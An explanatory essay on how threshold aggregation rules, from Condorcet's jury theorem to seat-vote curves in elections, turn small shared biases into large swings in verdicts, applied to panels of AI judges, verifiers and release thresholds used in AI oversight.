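# How threshold aggregation rules magnify small errors in AI oversight and voting

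## What is a threshold aggregation rule, and where does AI oversight use one?

A threshold aggregation rule combines many judgements into one yes-or-no outcome by checking whether support for "yes" reaches a set level. Jury trials, votes in parliament and exam pass marks all work this way. So do many of the methods AI developers use to check what their systems produce. For example, several language models may vote on whether an answer is right, or a test score may have to reach a minimum. These rules can turn a small change in the individual judgements into a large change in the outcome. If 1,001 judges independently choose between two answers, and each has a 52% chance of picking the right one, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If each judge's chance falls to 48%, the majority will be right only about 10% of the time.

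An *item* is one thing to judge, such as an answer, a step in a proof or a debate. A *judge* is a person or model that judges it, and a *vote* is a yes-or-no judgement. The *verdict* is the single outcome for the item once the votes or scores are combined. *Support* is the probability, or the share of judges, in favour of "yes". The *threshold* is the level that support has to reach, and the *margin* is the distance between the two. Majority vote is a threshold rule with the threshold at one half. If "yes" stands for the right answer in the example above, support moved from 0.52 to 0.48, so the margin was two percentage points above the threshold and then two below it.

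### Shared bias and noise

*Noise* is error that varies from one judgement to the next, with no common direction. For example, one judge may be strict today and another lenient. A *shared bias* is an error that pushes all or most judges the same way on the same kind of item.

Suppose an answer deserves 6.2 out of 10 and the pass mark is 6. Each judge's score misses the true value by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A single judge will pass the answer 58% of the time. Averaging the scores of 100 such judges reduces the standard deviation to a tenth of a point, because the errors mostly cancel, and the answer then passes 98% of the time.

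If every judge also marks the answer 0.3 points too low, perhaps because they all dislike its terse style, a single judge still passes it 46% of the time. The average of 100 judges centres on 5.9, and the answer passes only 16% of the time. The bias is less than a third of the size of the noise in one judge's score, but averaging reduces the noise and leaves the bias unchanged. When the bias is large enough to move the expected score across the threshold, the larger panel does worse than the single judge.

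The drop from 0.52 to 0.48 in the opening example is also a shared bias. If half the judges had lost four points and the other half had gained four, average support would have stayed at about 0.52 and the majority would still have been right about 90% of the time.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The arithmetic goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. The result then lay forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958, as Grofman, Owen and Feld recount in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983). Condorcet's setting has two options, exactly one of which is correct. The judges vote independently, and each is right with the same probability $p$, called competence, which is above one half. For an odd number $N$ of judges, the probability that the majority is right is

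$$P_N=\sum_{h=m}^{N}\binom{N}{h}\,p^{h}(1-p)^{N-h},\qquad m=\frac{N+1}{2}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $h$ judges are right, and the sum covers every $h$ that makes a majority. With three judges at $p=0.8$, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is right with probability 0.896. By the theorem, $P_N$ rises with every pair of judges added and approaches 1 as the panel grows. Convergence can be fast. Grofman and colleagues note that $P_N$ already exceeds 0.99 with 13 judges at $p=0.8$.

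If $p<\tfrac12$, each added pair of judges makes the majority less reliable, and $P_N$ approaches 0 as the panel grows, so the best panel is a single judge. If $p=\tfrac12$, panel size makes no difference. When each judge is right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 55% of the time with 11 judges, 66% with 101 and 90% with 1,001. When each judge is right 48% of the time, the figures are 45%, 34% and 10%.

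By the theorem, adding judges makes a panel more accurate if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. Two new judges can change the verdict only if the existing panel is one vote from flipping. In that case the panel is tied apart from its last judge, who is right with probability $p$. The new judges correct a wrong verdict if both are right, which has probability $(1-p)p^2$, and overturn a right verdict if both are wrong, which has probability $p(1-p)^2$. The first is more likely exactly when $p$ is above one half.

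An infinitely large panel would jump from always wrong to always right as $p$ passed one half. For a finite panel, Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, show that the probability climbs smoothly instead. The climb is steepest at one half, and it gets steeper as the panel grows. (Election researchers draw a related curve, with a party's share of seats plotted against its share of votes.)

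Of the conditions, equal competence matters least, at least for large panels. Grofman and colleagues show that the majority's chance of being right still approaches 1 as the panel grows if average competence stays above one half, however much individual judges differ. In a small panel, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when average competence is above one half. For example, if one judge is always right and two are each right 28% of the time, their average competence is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the perfect judge needs at least one other judge to vote the same way.

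Independence is the harder condition to meet. Even judges who vote secretly and never communicate may see the same misleading evidence or approach the question with the same concepts, so when one errs, the others are more likely to err as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats such common causes as the normal case.

Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.7 on every item. A majority of nine judges is then right 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right practically always. Now suppose each judge is right with probability 0.75 on 90% of items but only 0.25 on the other 10%, because something about those items misleads all the judges. Each judge is still right 70% of the time on average, but a majority of nine is now right only 86% of the time. A panel of 101 levels off at 90% because it gets almost all the ordinary items right and almost all the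 misleading ones wrong.

Applying the theorem separately to each kind of item does not save it. Votes on the misleading kind may well be independent, but competence there is below one half, so the reverse theorem applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, because holding all the common causes fixed makes independence plausible but makes it much less plausible that judges do better than chance in every case. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups become infallible, but defends the weaker idea that larger groups tend to do better. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) applies this to AI safety, where systematic bias and correlated errors can erode or even reverse the advantage of a majority. A later section covers the evidence on how strongly the errors of AI judges are correlated.

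### Why an overseer wants a single verdict

Judges can hold graded opinions, but many actions that depend on those opinions are all-or-nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives an example. Before release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model met either of two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model meets the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expert talent that a novel weapon requires. Anthropic judged that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. It held this view "with some uncertainty", but it still had to choose one set of safeguards, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

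Training a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it towards behaviour that earns reward, also requires a single number for each attempt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to look for flaws in them and score them. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0, and this score is the proof writer's reward. Because a reward can take more than two values, a developer who reduces it to a yes or no is choosing to do so. Training a verifier on graded proofs also requires someone to settle each proof's grade, or label, first.

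### Where oversight uses threshold rules

**Panels of model judges.** Here several different models judge the same item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* traces the appeal to Condorcet's logic.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes the reasoning that models from different providers, trained on different data, should make different errors, which a majority would then outvote. Its method takes the majority answer from three or four models of different families as the verdict, and uses the share of models that agree as a signal for when to abstain. Some panels score instead of voting. For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers could not get human experts to grade every diagnosis, so they had three models from three companies score them all and took the mean. A mean becomes a threshold rule only when someone sets a pass mark for it.

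**Repeated votes by one model.** A developer can also ask the same model many times. Shao and colleagues ran their final verifier eight times on each proof in one test and 32 times in another, and took the majority verdict. Repetition reduces the effect of random errors, since each run samples a different line of reasoning. It doesn't obviously protect against a misconception that affects every run.

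**Rules that need k of n approvals.** An overseer can set a threshold other than one half, such as two approvals out of three, nine out of ten, or all of them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof as soon as any of several checks finds a flaw. Shao and colleagues used an equally strict rule in their highest-compute searches, which refined candidate proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the rounds ran out.

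A **score cut-off** turns a graded score into a verdict according to whether the score reaches a threshold. Huang and colleagues tested their verifiers on olympiad solutions that humans had graded out of seven points, and counted only those with a seven as correct. Release thresholds such as CB-2 are also cut-offs, although people decide whether they have been met by weighing several kinds of evidence, without a formula.

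In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a third model picks the winner. A single judge casts the only vote, so the threshold applies to the judge's own opinion, and a slight leaning towards one side makes that side the outright winner.

A threshold rule's verdict can also become training data for the next model. To label new proofs without human graders, Shao and colleagues had their verifier analyse each proof several times. Further checks then examined every analysis that reported a flaw, and the analysis counted as valid if a majority of those checks confirmed it. If at least *k* valid analyses gave the proof the lowest score that any analysis had assigned, that score became the label. If no check upheld any flaw, the proof got full marks. This procedure, which places one threshold rule inside another, replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds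 of training, and its labels were used to train the verifier.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Consider two panels of nine judges, each judge right with probability 0.7, where both options are equally likely beforehand. One panel splits 5–4 and the other is unanimous, and both return "yes". Under Condorcet's conditions, if $k$ judges favour an option and $N-k$ oppose it, the odds that the option is correct are

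$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k-(N-k)}.$$

The narrow verdict is therefore right with probability 0.70, no better than one judge alone, while the unanimous verdict is right with probability above 0.999. Anyone who receives only the verdict, without the vote count, has to treat the two alike.

Keeping the vote count helps only to the extent that the judges are reliable. Grofman and colleagues describe a panel with two judges who are each right 80% of the time and a third who is always wrong. A two-to-one majority on this panel is right two times in three, but a unanimous verdict is always wrong because the third judge has voted for it.

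Cut-offs on scores discard information in the same way. If only seven points count as a pass, a solution with six points gets the same verdict as a blank page. A decent argument for this rule in mathematics is that a proof with a gap is not a proof. But some proofs near the cut-off have no clear verdict. Huang and colleagues write that when a verifier objects to a typo or an easily repaired slip, whether the proof is wrong "depends entirely on subjective criteria". A small shift in the judges' conventions would change the verdict on such proofs but not on hopeless ones.

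Some overseers make the threshold less abrupt by adding a third outcome for unclear cases. The labelling procedure in *DeepSeekMath-V2* discards a proof or sends it to human experts when the checks are inconclusive. Anthropic did something similar when it tested whether its model could run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed so easy that it could not separate strong models.

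Calculating a margin also requires a written threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic released the next version of the model, again judging that it fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Until a developer answers that question, outsiders can't tell from the scores and the verdict how close the verdict was to going the other way.

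## How do votes turn into seats?

In Britain, the United States and many other countries, voters elect a legislature from districts with one seat each. When two parties compete, the one with more than half of a district's votes wins the seat. A party wins the same single seat with 51% of the vote as with 81%, so this is a threshold rule with a cutoff of one half. The *seat-vote curve* plots a party's share of all the seats against its share of the overall vote.

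An overseer who judges many items gets the same kind of curve. Each item corresponds to a district, support for "yes" to the party's vote share, and a "yes" verdict to a seat. Two numbers describe most of the curve. *Responsiveness*, also called the swing ratio, is the curve's slope, or how many percentage points of seats a party gains for each extra point of votes. *Partisan bias* is a party's seat advantage when the votes split evenly.

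### The cube law and its general form

The best-known formula for the curve is the cube law, which is more than a century old. If a party wins a share $V$ of the votes and a share $S$ of the seats, its vote odds are $V/(1-V)$ and its seat odds are $S/(1-S)$. By the cube law, the seat odds equal the cube of the vote odds:

$$\frac{S}{1-S}=\left(\frac{V}{1-V}\right)^{3}.$$

A party with 52% of the votes has vote odds of 52 to 48, or 1.083. Cubing that gives seat odds of 1.271, or 56% of the seats. Similarly, 55% of the votes gives 65% of the seats, and 60% gives 77%. Near an even split, each extra point of votes adds about three points of seats. The curve flattens towards both ends because the vote and seat shares reach 0% and 100% together.

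The cube law leaves no room for the slope to differ between countries, or for the system to favour one party. In 1987 King and Browning, in *Democratic Representation and Partisan Bias in Congressional Elections*, let both vary. In the notation that later work uses, their formula is

$$\frac{S}{1-S}=e^{\lambda}\left(\frac{V}{1-V}\right)^{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is responsiveness and $\lambda$ is bias. The cube law is the case $\rho=3$, $\lambda=0$. With $\rho=1$ and no bias, seats are proportional to votes. As $\rho$ grows without limit, the curve approaches winner-take-all, where any majority of the votes brings every seat. A positive $\lambda$ multiplies the party's seat odds by the same factor at every level of the vote. For example, with $\rho=3$ and $\lambda=1$, half of the votes brings 73% of the seats.

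One can also measure this bias in votes, using the vote share the party needs to win half of the seats. If $\rho=3$ and $\lambda=0.12$, the party wins 53% of the seats with half of the votes, and needs only 49% of the votes to win half of the seats. The one-point advantage in votes becomes a three-point advantage in seats because the slope is three. For any small bias, the bias in seats is the bias in votes multiplied by the slope.

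### Tufte's test of 132 elections

For decades, people who cited the cube law usually checked it informally against a few elections. In 1973, Tufte's *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Two-Party Systems* tested it on 132 elections in six systems: Great Britain, New Zealand, the US House of Representatives, and the state legislatures of Michigan, New Jersey and New York.

He began by fitting a straight line to the results from each system. A straight line can't be right at the extremes, but in these elections the winning party always got less than 65% of the vote, and in that range the line fits well. Its slope is the swing ratio. The line crosses 50% of the seats at the share of the vote a party needs to win half of the legislature, and the difference between that share and 50% is the bias, measured in votes.

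| System and period | Swing ratio | Votes needed for half the seats | Favoured party and bias in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1945–1970 | 2.83 | 50.2% (Labour) | Conservatives, 0.2 points |
| New Zealand, 1946–1969 | 2.27 | 51.4% (Labour) | National, 1.4 points |
| US House, 1900–1970 | 2.09 | 48.0% (Democrats) | Democrats, 2.0 points |
| Michigan, 1950–1968 | 2.06 | 52.1% (Democrats) | Republicans, 2.1 points |
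| New Jersey, 1926–1947 | 2.10 | 61.3% (Democrats) | Republicans, 11.3 points |
| New Jersey, 1947–1969 | 3.65 | 52.0% (Democrats) | Republicans, 2.0 points |
| New York, 1934–1966 | 1.28 | 54.3% (Democrats) | Republicans, 4.3 points |

The slopes run from 1.3 in New York to 3.7 in New Jersey after 1947, so the same gain in votes brought almost three times as many seats in New Jersey as in New York. The lines fit the three countries better than the three states. During some periods in the states, a party's share of seats had almost no correlation with its share of votes.

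To test the cube law, Tufte took logarithms of both sides, which turns the law into a straight line relating the log of the seat odds to the log of the vote odds, with a slope of 3 and an intercept of 0. He ran seven tests, two of them on overlapping periods of US history, and only Great Britain passed, with a slope of 2.88 and an intercept of −0.02. In the other six tests, the slopes ranged from 1.33 to 2.52, and every system had a statistically significant bias. Even the British result is based on only eight elections, and Tufte found that a straight line relating seat share directly to vote share fitted them just as well.

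He proposed replacing the cube law with the rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of votes brings about 2.5 extra points of seats. This rule predicted his data better than the cube law did, but he called it very crude, and his table shows that no single slope describes both New York and Britain.

### Bias and steepness are different faults

Tufte compared two lopsided systems in New Jersey. In the state's congressional elections from 1964 to 1970, the slope was 1.6 but the bias was 7 percentage points of the vote. In its state assembly elections from 1965 to 1969, the bias was under one point but the slope was 3.6 because some districts elected several members at once.

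A single result might not reveal the difference. By Tufte's figures, the favoured party in the congressional elections would win about 69% of the seats with 55% of the votes. In the assembly, ignoring its small bias, either party would win 68% with the same votes. The systems come apart when the other party does well. With 55% of the votes, the disfavoured party would get about 47% of the congressional seats, but still 68% of the assembly. (In 1966 the Democrats did in fact win nine of the state's 15 congressional seats with fewer votes than the Republicans, a kind of reversal that a later section takes up.)

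Tufte thought a biased system "hardly defensible" in a democracy, but thought a steep one might be a reasonable choice. King and Browning give the example of a party that wins 75% of the seats with 55% of the votes. This result could come from a severe bias or from a fair but steep curve, and distinguishing the two requires estimating both $\lambda$ and $\rho$.

In King and Browning's estimates from congressional elections between 1950 and 1984, Indiana had almost no bias but a $\rho$ of 5.7, so a small majority of votes brought most of its seats. In Texas $\rho$ was close to 1, but the bias was so large that the Democrats could have won a majority of seats with less than 30% of the votes. Ignoring bias also distorts estimates of $\rho$. When King and Browning re-ran the estimates with the bias $\lambda$ fixed at zero, $\rho$ came out too high about one and a half times as often as too low.

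### Why the slope depends on close districts

A gain in votes changes the winner only in districts where it moves the party past 50%. If a party gains one point in every district, it picks up the seats where it previously had between 49% and 50%. If 3% of districts are in that range, its share of seats rises three points for the one-point gain in votes, a slope of 3. If 1% of districts are in that range, the slope is 1.

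The slope is therefore the density of districts at the threshold. If the districts' vote shares follow a bell curve centred on 50%, the slope at an even split is about 40 divided by the standard deviation in percentage points. A standard deviation of 20 points gives a slope of 2, and one of 13.3 points gives the cube law's slope of 3.

At one extreme Tufte describes, every district is a copy of the whole country, so a party with slightly more than half of the votes wins every seat and the slope at the threshold is enormous. At the other, every voter is their own district and sits in parliament, so seats match votes exactly and the slope is 1. The slope can also fall below 1 when mapmakers or voters leave almost no districts near the threshold.

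Something like this happened to the US House. Tufte's estimate of its slope fell from 2.8 for the elections of 1948–1952 to 0.7 for those of 1966–1970. The share of House seats won by less than five points fell from 22% in 1958 to 13% in 1970. The distribution of districts by vote share had once had a single peak near the middle, but now had two, one of safe Republican seats and one of safe Democratic seats. The 0.7 estimate is shaky because it comes from three elections with similar vote shares, but one would expect a decline in close districts to flatten the curve.

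Tufte blamed incumbents who helped draw their own district boundaries, noting that close contests had not become rarer in the Senate, where the boundaries are state borders. However, in *Enhancing Democracy Through Legislative Redistricting*, Gelman and King (1994) studied 267 elections to state legislatures and found that redrawing boundaries made the curve steeper on average, because it separated incumbents from voters who knew them and left everyone less certain of winning. The two sides disagree about how mapmakers affect the number of close districts, but both accept that close districts make the curve steep.

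The number of seats a party gains also depends on whether all districts move together. Suppose a party had between 49% and 50% of the vote in twelve districts and between 48% and 49% in eight. A one-point gain everywhere wins it twelve seats. A two-point gain in half of the districts and none in the other half has the same average, but wins only about ten of the twenty seats. Tufte shows that the even gain wins more whenever there are fewer districts further from 50%, as is usually the case.

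He expected Britain to have a steeper curve than the United States for this reason. The standard deviation of district swings around the national average was about 1.8 points in Britain, where the slope was 2.83, and 5.4 points in the United States, where it was 1.93. This is weak evidence because it covers only two countries, which also differ in how many close districts they have. Within the United States, the slope was usually higher in years with a presidential contest, when national politics presumably weighs more on local races, though the elections of 1892–1910 showed the reverse.

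Bias has different causes. A party wastes votes when it wins districts by huge margins, which can happen because its supporters live close together or because its opponents drew the map. It gains when its seats come from districts with few voters. Part of the Democrats' long advantage in the House came from low-turnout districts in the South, which added many seats but few votes to the party's total.

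### Drawing the curve from one election

Fitting a line to past elections requires several elections under the same rules. American states redraw their districts every ten years, which usually leaves five elections per map. David Butler, who studied British elections, introduced a method in 1951 that needs only one. It assumes *uniform swing*, meaning that when a party's average vote changes, its vote changes by the same amount in every district. If $v_d$ is the party's vote share in district $d$ and there are $L$ districts, a swing of $\delta$ gives it the seat share

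$$S(V+\delta)=\frac{1}{L}\,\#\{d : v_d+\delta>\tfrac12\},$$

where the symbol # stands for the number of districts that meet the condition. To draw the curve, one starts with the actual results, adds a point to every district, counts the seats, adds another point, and so on in both directions.

Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2018), in *Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies*, give an example of ten districts with Democratic vote shares of 48, 49, 49, 49, 59, 61, 65, 65, 65 and 90%. The average is 60%, and the Democrats win six seats. If they lose ten points in every district, their average drops to 50%, but they lose only the district that started at 59% and still win five seats. If they lose another ten points, their average drops to 40% and they lose the four districts that started between 61% and 65%, which leaves them only the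 district that started at 90%.

Tufte used the method on the 1968 House election, in which the Democrats won 50.9% of the votes and 55.4% of the seats. With one more point in every district, they would have won four more of the 435 seats, and with one point less they would have lost two. A two-point shift would have gained them nine seats or lost them six. The slope is about 1, and the bias is about 3 points of votes. The line he fitted to the 1966–1970 elections gave a bias of 7.9 points. Both methods show a flat curve, but their estimates of the bias differ by about 5 points.

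No real swing is exactly uniform. *Estimating the Electoral Consequences of Legislative Redistricting* (Gelman and King, 1990) plotted the Democratic vote in each Ohio district in 1974 against its vote in 1972. Under uniform swing, the points would have formed a straight line, but they were scattered around one. Gelman and King therefore modelled each district's vote as the sum of a lasting local lean, a statewide swing and a random term. In the three states they studied, the random term had a standard deviation of about five percentage points in a close district. They used the model to simulate many hypothetical elections from one real election. The curve is then the average share of seats in these simulations at each level of the vote, and the estimates of its slope and bias come with margins of error.

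Five elections, let alone one, leave plenty of room for chance, so without a margin of error, nobody can tell whether a new map has changed the system or the parties have had an unusual year.

Despite the scatter, uniform swing predicts seat totals well. Katz and colleagues tested it on 646 elections to US state legislatures. For each one, they took the district results of the previous election, added the actual statewide swing, and compared the predicted share of seats with the real one. The median error was zero, and half of the errors lay between −2.5 and +2.1 percentage points. Larger swings did not make the predictions worse. Uniform swing probably predicts totals well because random gains and losses in individual districts mostly cancel out. Katz and colleagues still recommend adding a random term in applied work.

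They then used uniform swing to estimate slope and bias for 963 legislatures. Most slopes fell between 1 and 3, and most biases shifted seat share by no more than ten percentage points in either direction. Gelman and King's study of 267 state elections found an average slope of about 2. The cube law's slope of 3 is thus towards the high end for American legislatures.

### Partisan symmetry

A system can treat the parties equally without giving them seats in proportion to their votes. The usual standard is *partisan symmetry*, which means that each party would win the same share of the seats if it received the same share of the votes. In symbols, $S(V)=1-S(1-V)$ for every $V$, where $S(V)$ is one party's share of the seats when its share of the votes is $V$. For example, if the Democrats would win 75% of the seats with 55% of the votes, symmetry requires that the Republicans would also win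 75% with 55%.

Katz and colleagues define bias as half of the gap between the two parties:

$$\beta(V)=\frac{S(V)-[1-S(1-V)]}{2}.$$

Partisan bias is the share of seats that would have to change hands to make the outcome symmetric. In a ten-district example, the bias is zero when the votes split evenly, since each party wins five seats. But the Democrats win six seats with 60% of the vote, while the Republicans would win nine with the same share. The bias is then 15 percentage points against the Democrats, which a check at 50% alone would miss.

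Checking symmetry means comparing the seats each party would win with the same share of the vote. Normally only one of those results has happened, so the other has to be estimated with an assumption such as uniform swing. Wisconsin's elections in 2012 and 2014 came close to providing both. In 2012 the Republicans averaged about 48% of the vote across the districts of the state's lower house and won about 60% of the seats. In 2014, with the same map, the Democrats averaged about 48% and won about 36%. The bias is half the difference in seats, or about 12 points in the Republicans' favour.

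Not everyone accepts symmetry as the test of fairness. Eguia (2022), in *A Measure of Partisan Advantage in Redistricting*, points out that if one party's supporters cluster in cities, a map drawn without regard to party will still be asymmetric. A majority of the US Supreme Court has also declined to treat asymmetry alone as reliable proof of an unconstitutional map. Katz and colleagues reply that removing the intention to harm a party does not remove the harm, since a mapmaker who knew nothing about the voters could draw the same map as a partisan. The disagreement is mostly about blame. If the question is whether the system favours one side, and not who is responsible, the symmetry test answers it. (A later section applies the same test to AI judges.)

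### Two recent elections

In the United Kingdom's July 2024 general election, the Labour Party won 33.7% of the valid votes (9,708,716 of 28,809,340) and 63% of the seats (411 of 650), according to UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*. The Conservatives won 23.7% of the votes and 19% of the seats (121). Europe Elects (2024) calculated a score of 24.0 for the election on the Gallagher index, which measures the mismatch between votes and seats on a scale from 0 to 100. That was the highest British score since at least the Second World War, and no other national parliament in Europe scored above 13.

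With more than two parties, a candidate can win a seat with well under half of the votes, so the two-party formula no longer applies. Gary King (1990), in *Electoral Responsiveness and Partisan Bias in Multiparty Democracies*, extended it to any number of parties. As Voteview's *Gary King's Electoral Responsiveness and Partisan Bias Model* (2009) writes the model, each party has its own bias $\lambda_j$, and the expected seats of parties $j$ and $k$ are in the ratio

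$$\frac{S_j}{S_k}=e^{\lambda_j-\lambda_k}\left(\frac{V_j}{V_k}\right)^{\rho}.$$

Labour had 1.42 times as many votes as the Conservatives and 3.4 times as many seats. A slope of about 3.5 would explain that without any bias. But the Liberal Democrats won 72 seats with 3.5 million votes, while Reform UK won five with 4.1 million. No slope can explain why the party with fewer votes won fourteen times as many seats, so the difference must come from the bias terms, which here reflect where each party's voters lived and which opponents it faced.

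The US House election of November 2026 had a larger winning margin and a much smaller bonus. *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (Montanaro and Conley, 2026) put the national vote at about 56% for the Democrats and 42% for the Republicans, or 57% of the two-party vote for the Democrats. PBS News reported on 22 November that the party had won at least 258 of the 435 seats, or 59% (*Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). The counts were not yet final, but later changes are unlikely to change these figures much. The cube law would have given the Democrats about 70% of the seats, and Tufte's rule of thumb 68%.

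The national totals fit two explanations equally well. If the system has no bias, the slope $\rho$ is only about 1.3. If the slope is 2, as in the average state legislature, the Republicans have an advantage and would win about 55% of the seats in an evenly split election. Results from individual districts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### The case for a steep curve

Some people defend a steep curve because they value decisive government. It turns a modest lead in votes into a working majority in the legislature, so one party can govern and voters know whom to hold responsible. King and Browning add that a steep curve encourages parties to compete, because extra votes win the most seats when the race is close. They also think the cube law gives minorities some protection, because its curve is flat at the ends, where a large party needs many more votes to take the last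 few seats from a small one.

Gelman and King write that almost all scholars of American politics consider a more responsive system healthier, while scholars in most other countries prefer proportional representation, with a slope near 1. The Electoral Reform Society's *How many votes did Labour get in 2024?* (2025) argues against the British system, under which a government can look far stronger in parliament than it is among voters.

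The defence depends on the winning side having to govern as a group, which is particular to legislatures. An overseer who passes or fails a thousand separate answers gains nothing from a larger majority of passes. The overseer needs each verdict to be right, and when the curve is steep, a small difference in support decides many of them.

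## How does a small shared bias become a large change in verdicts?

In the election model of oversight, judges are voters, items are districts, and "yes" verdicts are seats. A shared bias that lowers support by three points on every item is then a uniform three-point swing.

No published study appears to have fitted a seat-vote curve to an AI panel's verdicts, so this mapping is an inference. The arithmetic below follows from the voting rule, but experiments have only partly established whether real AI judges swing together and how many of their items lie near the threshold.

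The model suits AI judges better than voters in one way. Each district has its own voters, but an overseer usually sends every item to the same few models with the same instructions, so a quirk in one model or prompt affects all the items. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models hiring pipelines, grant panels and AI juries with a single set of equations, in which a judge's bias also affects every item.

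Shared bias is also close to what election researchers call partisan bias. If an overseer plots the share of "yes" verdicts against the support that unbiased judges would have given, a three-point shared bias moves the whole curve three points sideways, just as a partisan bias measured in votes moves the curve of seats against votes. In both cases, the change in verdicts or seats is roughly the bias multiplied by the slope of the curve.

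### Magnification within one item

Suppose $n$ independent judges vote on one item, where $n$ is odd, and each votes "yes" with probability $p$. A single judge's vote decides the verdict only if the other $n-1$ judges split evenly. At $p=\tfrac12$, the probability of an even split is $\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}/2^{\,n-1}$. If $p$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, each judge has an extra chance $\delta$ of voting "yes", and any of the $n$ judges could be the one whose vote decides. The probability of a "yes" verdict therefore rises by $\delta$ times

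$$n\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

Liu (2026) derives the same slope in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, a study of repeated votes by one model. The slope grows with the square root of the panel size, so doubling the slope takes four times as many judges. The table shows the slope for several panel sizes and how verdicts change when a three-point bias moves support from 0.515 to 0.485.

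| Judges | Slope at one half | Chance of "yes" at support 0.515 | Chance of "yes" at support 0.485 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 9 | 2.5 | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| 101 | 8.0 | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| 1,001 | 25 | 82.9% | 17.1% |

The slope for a panel of nine judges is about the same as in Tufte's rule of thumb for legislatures, where a party gains 2.5 percentage points of seats for each extra point of votes. The match is a coincidence, because Tufte's slope depends on how districts differ from one another, not on how many people vote in each.

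A panel magnifies a bias only near the threshold. The chance of a "yes" verdict rises from 0 to 1 as support does, so if it rises faster than support in the middle, it must rise more slowly elsewhere. Three judges magnify a small shift when support is between 0.21 and 0.79, nine judges between 0.28 and 0.72, and 101 judges only between 0.40 and 0.60. Outside these ranges, the panel shrinks the shift. For example, if support falls from 0.80 to 0.77, the chance that nine judges return "yes" falls by only 1.5 points, from 98.0% to 96.5%.

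### Magnification across items

Now suppose the panel is so large that it returns "yes" whenever support is above one half. A shared bias then changes the verdict on an item only if it pushes support towards the threshold by more than the item's margin. For an item with support of 0.52, the verdict flips if the bias lowers support by 0.03, but not if it lowers support by 0.01 or raises it by 0.03.

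The share of verdicts that change is therefore the share of items whose margin is smaller than the bias, on the side from which the bias pushes. If $f(\tau)$ is the density of items at the threshold $\tau$, a small bias of size $b$ changes a share of about

$$b\,f(\tau).$$

A density of 2 means each percentage point of support near the threshold contains about 2% of the items. The same rule links the slope of a seat-vote curve to the number of close districts.

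Here is what a three-point bias against "yes" does to three sets of items when the threshold is 0.5:

| Support across the items | Density at the threshold | "Yes" verdicts before | "Yes" verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 0.60, standard deviation 0.15 | 2.1 | 75% | 68% |
| Bell curve, mean 0.52, standard deviation 0.05 | 7.4 | 66% | 42% |
| Half the items near 0.1, half near 0.9 | almost 0 | 50% | 50% |

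The bias is the same size in every row, but it changes about 7% of the verdicts when support averages 0.60 and 23% when support clusters around 0.52. In the last row, it changes almost no verdicts, even though average support is exactly at the threshold. An overseer who knows only the average support can't tell how many verdicts the bias will change.

In the table, the bias lowers support by the same number of points for every item. This is an approximation, because support can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Arbuzov instead adds the bias to the logarithm of the odds, so a bias that lowers support from 0.50 to 0.47 lowers it from 0.90 only to 0.89. For a small bias, the two methods give nearly the same results, because the verdicts that change are on items near the threshold, where both methods lower support by about three points.

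### How panel size and the spread of items combine

For a panel of any size, the slope of the overall curve is the average of the slopes within the individual items, so it would be wrong to multiply the two slopes together. With a single judge, the overall slope is exactly 1, because a three-point loss of support lowers the share of "yes" verdicts by three points however the items are spread. As the panel grows, the slope moves towards the density of items at the threshold.

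For the items with mean support of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a three-point bias lowers the share of "yes" verdicts from 52% to 49% with one judge, from 55% to 48% with nine, from 61% to 44% with 101, and from 66% to 42% with a very large panel. For the items with support near 0.1 and 0.9, the same bias still lowers the share by three points with one judge, but by only about a tenth of a point with nine. A large panel therefore magnifies a shared bias when the density of items at the threshold is above 1, and dampens it when the density is below 1. If the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it does neither.

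The slopes within one item are also upper limits for a real panel, because they apply in full only when every item has support of exactly one half and the judges err independently. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### The same slope magnifies competence

A steep curve also makes a panel useful. The same steepness that lets a four-point bias ruin a panel of 1,001 judges makes the majority right 90% of the time when each judge is right 52% of the time. An overseer who flattens the curve to limit the damage from bias also loses some of this gain in accuracy.

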